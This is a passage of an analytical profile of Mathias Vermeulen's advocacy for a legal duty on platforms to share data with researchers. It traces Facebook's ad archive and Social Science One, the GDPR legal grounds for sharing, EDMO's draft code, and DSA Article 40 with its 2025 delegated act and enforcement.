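The letter described its signatories as independent researchers, and Mozilla's announcement included his Brussels university among their institutions, although he also worked for Mozilla. This was slightly awkward, but the letter stated both affiliations, so readers could see the connection.

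The tool performed worse than the April review suggested. Before the European elections of May 2019, researchers who had planned to track political advertising could download the data they needed on only two days in six weeks, according to a New York Times report that Vermeulen cites. They documented the tool's faults instead. Verdict, a technology news site, reported that Mozilla had found "12 major bugs". Vermeulen says a French government study confirmed the problems.

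Repairs alone would not have supplied the missing targeting data. That data matters because an advert's text doesn't show whom the advertiser wanted to reach, or whether different groups saw different messages. According to Vermeulen, Facebook replied privately that releasing the targeting criteria would violate its GDPR commitments.

That answer is somewhat convincing when an advertiser uploads a list of named customers or targets a very small group, but much less so when it targets a category such as women over 50 in Lyon, which identifies nobody. Vermeulen himself lists advertisers' targeting options among data that is mostly not personal, and so largely outside the GDPR.

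Researchers at New York University later built a browser extension to collect the targeting data from users' screens. Facebook ordered them in a letter to shut it down and delete the data they had collected. Its executives continued to cite the archive as proof of good conduct. When Twitter announced that it would stop running political adverts, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said her company did not need to do the same because it was "leading on transparency".

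In its final assessment of the code, the Commission sided with the researchers, calling the lack of access to data "a fundamental shortcoming" and describing what the platforms had provided as "episodic and arbitrary". It wanted a more structured model of cooperation between platforms and researchers, while Vermeulen concluded that only a legal duty would be enough.

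## What has he argued for at AWO?

At AWO, Vermeulen has mainly argued for a legal duty to share platform data with independent researchers. He released a draft of his essay "The Keys to the Kingdom" in November 2020, and the Knight First Amendment Institute published the revised version in July 2021. The EU created such a duty in 2022, in Article 40 of the DSA. Researchers have still found it hard to get data, partly because platforms control one of the two routes to it.

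### What researchers want to see

Vermeulen divides platform data into three kinds, which the GDPR treats differently. Much of it is not about identifiable people. This includes the factors that decide how a feed ranks posts, figures on how often moderators enforce a rule, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to different users and compares their reactions. The GDPR does not cover this data, so a platform that withholds it needs another reason, such as a trade secret. Account details and IP addresses are personal data, which a platform may share only on a legal ground and with safeguards. The third kind reveals someone's politics, religion, health or sexuality, and the GDPR prohibits its use unless an exception applies.

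He argues that researchers need all three to explain disinformation as well as describe it. In 2020 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research group, and the BBC counted more than 80 million interactions on public Facebook pages with websites known for false claims about COVID-19. Links to the World Health Organization and the main US public health agency got about 12 million. Researchers can tell from such counts that the material spread, but not whether Facebook's recommendations spread it or who believed it.

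Facebook had better evidence about its recommendations. According to an internal report that The Wall Street Journal obtained, 64% of people who joined an extremist group on Facebook did so only because its algorithm had recommended the group. Vermeulen also wanted outsiders to test the companies' remedies, such as warning labels. Even Facebook's fact-checking partners did not know how much their work reduced the spread of false stories.

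### Social Science One

He cited Facebook's advertising archive as one example of voluntary access going wrong. Social Science One is a better test of his argument, because the academics who ran it had Facebook's cooperation and badly wanted it to succeed.

Gary King of Harvard and Nate Persily of Stanford announced the project in April 2018. A commission of senior academics would agree with Facebook on the scope of the research, and independent scholars would receive the data. That July the project promised about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data, covering almost every public link Facebook users had clicked. In September 2019 it released 7 gigabytes, covering 32 million links. The funders complained that the 83 scholars they had selected had received only part of the data they expected, and that some could not complete their research. In December the project's own leaders and European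 advisers called the situation "untenable".

The difference in size may exaggerate the failure, since summary figures take up far less space than records of individual clicks. But the data was less useful than researchers had hoped. Facebook had no system for giving outsiders access and had to build one. It also said that the GDPR and a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analysing individuals' data, even with the names removed. The academics thought the GDPR was more permissive and asked platforms for a written legal analysis, but eventually complied with Facebook's interpretation. The compromise was to use differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures so that nobody can work out what one person did. According to Vermeulen, this greatly reduced the value of the research.

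He objects that one company's reading of the law determined what everyone else could study, but he does not accuse anyone of bad faith. He thought a later Facebook project on the 2020 US election was promising, but only Facebook's employees could handle the raw data.

### Why he wanted a legal duty

A platform that shares personal data needs one of the six legal grounds in the GDPR. Vermeulen accepts that two of them, consent and legitimate interest, would already allow sharing with researchers, but he objects to how they would work in practice.

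A line in the terms of service would probably not be enough for consent, because users cannot negotiate those terms. Users must also know what they are agreeing to, which is difficult when researchers choose their questions after the data exists. They can withdraw at any time, even during a study. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and may behave differently because they know they are being studied.

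Legitimate interest does not require the user's permission, but the platform must show that the purpose is legitimate, that the sharing is necessary, and that users' rights do not outweigh that purpose. To do this, the platform would have to examine the researcher's question, methods and safeguards, and could reject a project because it disliked the topic. Vermeulen sees the same danger with consent, since the platform would still have to assess the research design.

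His solution relies on a third ground, under which a company may share data because the law requires it to. If a regulator approves the project and orders the platform to share, the company no longer has to judge the research and can no longer cite legal uncertainty to refuse. This is the strongest part of the essay because it recognizes that the real problem with voluntary access is that the company under scrutiny decides whether to share, more than any prohibition in the GDPR. However, the solution works only if a regulator actually takes over that decision.

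### The privacy objection

The platforms' concern about privacy has some basis. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook closed or restricted several of the interfaces that researchers had used. EDMO, an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, accepts much of the platforms' objection in its *Report of the European Digital Media Observatory’s Working Group* (2022). The report says that research into causes needs data on individuals, which is often impossible to anonymise because a long record of someone's activity can identify them even without a name. It also says that many researchers worry about the standard of data ethics in their own fields.

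Vermeulen replies that the GDPR has special rules for research and allows it with proper safeguards. Researchers would have to prove they could keep the data secure. An independent body could also hold the data in a protected environment, much as a French centre already does for confidential data.

That is a good legal answer, but it barely covers what users want. A legal duty means nobody has to ask them, and the GDPR's research exemptions can limit their right to see what researchers hold about them. In 2012 Vermeulen and Bellanova objected to police reusing data that passengers gave to airlines, whereas here he supports the reuse of data that people gave to a social network. The two positions are compatible, since the GDPR presumes that research is consistent with the original purpose, and researchers, unlike police, have no power to arrest people. But he is asking users to accept a risk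 for the public's benefit, and he could have said so more directly in the essay.

### A code of conduct that stayed a draft

Even with a legal duty, someone has to decide on the safeguards. Vermeulen proposed doing this through a code of conduct under Article 40 of the GDPR (unrelated to Article 40 of the DSA). The code would define who counts as a researcher, how each side must protect the data, when data is anonymous enough, and what platforms must tell their users. It would also help researchers who wanted data outside the DSA's procedure.

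The European Data Protection Supervisor had already encouraged such a code in January 2020, and EDMO began a public consultation on one three days before Vermeulen released his draft. EDMO then formed a working group of twelve, chaired by Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University and including employees of Meta, Google and Twitter. Vermeulen was not a member, but the group hired AWO, "led by Mathias Vermeulen and Ravi Naik", to draft the code and advise on the GDPR. AWO wrote 146 pages of briefing notes, then prepared the draft with Tromble in early 2022. The firm worked under the group's guidance, so the code is not a statement of Vermeulen's own views.

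Its most original part is a way of grading risk, which he explained in *Researcher Access to Platform Data* (2022), an article for the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. Researchers ask how private users would expect the data to be, and how much harm its use or misuse could do. Together, the answers determine the safeguards. A politician's public posts would presumably score low on both questions, while private messages about an illness would score high.

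Platforms would still be gatekeepers under the draft code, because they would have to check a researcher's safeguards before signing a contract. The working group therefore called for an independent body to review proposals instead. The code also still needed an owner, an accredited monitoring body and approval from a data-protection authority. In September 2022 Vermeulen thought it "very likely" that the independent body would exist within 18 months. More than two years later, in a report on a pilot project, EDMO (2024) was still collecting lessons for an access system that was not yet in place. EDMO's *Access To Data*, an undated web page, still calls the code a draft.

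### How much of his proposal became law

The European Commission published its proposal for the DSA on 15 December 2020, 18 days after Vermeulen released his draft essay. The proposal included a duty to share data with researchers, so he can hardly have been the source of the idea. Others had made a similar case before him. In June 2020 Jef Ausloos and colleagues published a study for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, on what platform regulation could learn from data access in other industries. Vermeulen cites the study and thanks Ausloos for his help.

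He may have had more influence on the negotiations that followed. In his 2022 article he disclosed that he had advised the Commission, members of the Parliament and national governments on the new rules. There is no public record of what he told them or whether it changed the text. According to one of his professional profiles, the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission have cited his work, but this remains unconfirmed. The easily confirmed citations are in EDMO's report, whose draft code AWO helped write, and in academic work such as *The Legal Significance of Independent Research Based on Article 40 DSA* (2025).

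The table compares his essay with the law, mostly as his 2022 article described it.

| What he wanted in 2021 | What the EU adopted |
|---|---|
| A legal duty to share data with researchers | Yes, for very large platforms and search engines |
| Platforms should not judge the research | Yes for non-public data: a regulator approves the researcher and the project |
| Access for more than just academics | Largely: civil society groups qualify if they do scientific research in the public interest |
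| No refusal simply because of security or trade secrets | Partly: a platform can ask to change a request on these grounds, but commercial interests should not block necessary data |
| An independent body to help vet research | Partly: the DSA mentions an "independent advisory mechanism" |
| Access outside the regulator's procedure | Partly: researchers can ask platforms directly for public data |
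| Detailed rules on sharing data in line with the GDPR | A later law, the delegated act of July 2025, sets out procedures, safeguards and technical conditions |

To get non-public data, a researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, which is usually Ireland. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, explain why they need the data, describe how they will protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the platform has 15 days to provide the data or ask for a change, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide on that change.

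This is close to what Vermeulen had asked for. In *Finally Access*, Ohme and Seiling list the kinds of data researchers can request, including records of what users saw, moderation decisions and figures on recommendations. Such data would help answer the causal questions in his essay.

The procedure could not start without the delegated act, a secondary law that fills in the details. Vermeulen expected it within 18 months of September 2022, but it took almost twice that long. The Commission adopted it on 2 July 2025, according to VBB's *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025). Van de Kerkhof notes in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (2025) that the act also specifies what platforms and national authorities must publish to help researchers make requests. This is useful because outsiders cannot easily ask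 for data they do not know exists. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026).

### Platforms as gatekeepers again

Researchers who want public data, by contrast, apply directly to the platform, as the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. In 2022 Vermeulen wrote that companies would "no longer be the final arbiter" of access. For public data, this proved too optimistic. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) found that companies still decide who gets access and that each may interpret the law in its own way. In 2024 Meta also shut down CrowdTangle, its main tool for studying public posts. Vermeulen had used the tool's name as shorthand for this part of the law.

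Vermeulen helped document how platforms gave researchers access to data. In April 2024 the Commission published a *Status Report* (2024) on the subject for a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. In *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA*, Correia de Carvalho (2024) explains that the Commission did not write the report, and that it builds on work by Vermeulen and an institute at George Washington University. The report covered the period before the delegated act, when regulators had barely begun vetting researchers. All the platforms it examined except Booking.com and Wikipedia required an application form.

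Correia de Carvalho identified three demands that went beyond the DSA:

- **Location:** Google accepted only researchers based in the EU, and TikTok only those in the EU or the United States.
- **Research plans:** most platforms wanted a detailed account of the design and methods, and TikTok even asked for a summary of the literature review.
- **Advance copies:** YouTube, TikTok, Meta and LinkedIn required researchers to send them their findings before publication.

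Vermeulen had warned about the second in 2021, when he wrote that making researchers explain their plans to a platform could jeopardise their independence. The first is more open to argument. Correia de Carvalho believes that the research has to concern the EU but the researcher can live anywhere. In 2022 Vermeulen had read the rules for non-public data more narrowly and expected that a team would need a European researcher as its main applicant.

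Regulators and courts have since begun to enforce the duty. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* lists three breaches, including giving researchers too little access to public data. German courts also granted Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to X data for research on possible manipulation of the Hungarian elections, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*. These cases support Vermeulen's view that a legal duty achieves more than a promise, since nobody could have fined X for breaking a voluntary code. But Democracy Reporting International had to sue for its data, which is a poor way to get it during an election.

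Other assessments are gloomier. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* applies its title to the whole access system. OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO* criticises platforms' research interfaces for providing only a "superficial slice" of public content. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), which draws on an 18-month pilot, blames misaligned incentives, the imbalance of power between platforms and universities, and slow procedures. The first problem casts doubt on Vermeulen's prediction that a legal duty would change platforms' incentives. The duty has probably changed them only where a company expects a penalty. The procedure for non-public data opened only in late 2025, so it is too early to call it a failure.

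### Whose interests access serves

Even if the system worked well, it would not suit every researcher. The DSA allows access only for research on systemic risks in the EU and on platforms' efforts to reduce them. Vermeulen describes the researchers as "quasi-auditors", whose findings help the Commission and independent auditors check whether a company is obeying the law. This is useful to regulators, but it excludes scholars who just want to study how people behave online.

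In *Access to Social Media Data for Public Interest Research*, Bundtzen and Schwieter (2023) wanted vetting to cover research on social media's effects on society in general, and wanted to close loopholes that could give companies, governments or the police access to the data. Their paper came out of an ISD working group in late 2022, and they thank Vermeulen as one of the group's speakers and contributors. The paper recommends building on EDMO's draft code, but AWO had drafted that code, so this is not quite an independent endorsement.

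Another worry is that research could help justify mass data collection. EDMO's working group said that asking for data did not mean endorsing the platforms' business models or encouraging them to collect more. This is a fair statement of intent, but the group also wanted to follow individuals over time, which is easier if platforms keep detailed records for years.

AWO has an interest too, because it takes platforms to court and can use what researchers discover. Vermeulen has been open about his funding. In 2022 he named Mozilla, the Knight First Amendment Institute, George Washington University and Reset as supporters of his work on the subject.

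### Enforcing the DSA and the AI Act

His signed comments on enforcing the DSA date mainly from 2021 to 2023. In his 2022 article he doubted that national regulators would always have the skills to judge complex research proposals, especially those involving sensitive data, so he wanted independent experts to help. This concern matters most in Ireland, whose regulator has the final say on most requests. He also thought the revised code of practice on disinformation would work better than the first, because regulators could take a company's compliance with it into account under the DSA, but he added that signing the code would not give a company a "free pass".

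In November 2023 he and his AWO colleague Laureline Lemoine wrote a post for the DSA Observatory on what the law could mean for research and campaign groups outside the EU. Lemoine also discussed enforcement in an online talk for the think tank interface in February 2024, but the views she gave were her own. Vermeulen does not seem to have published a signed response to the 2025 delegated act or the fine on X.

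He also appears to have said very little in public about the AI Act. AWO's advice to clients on artificial intelligence doesn't show what he thinks of the law.
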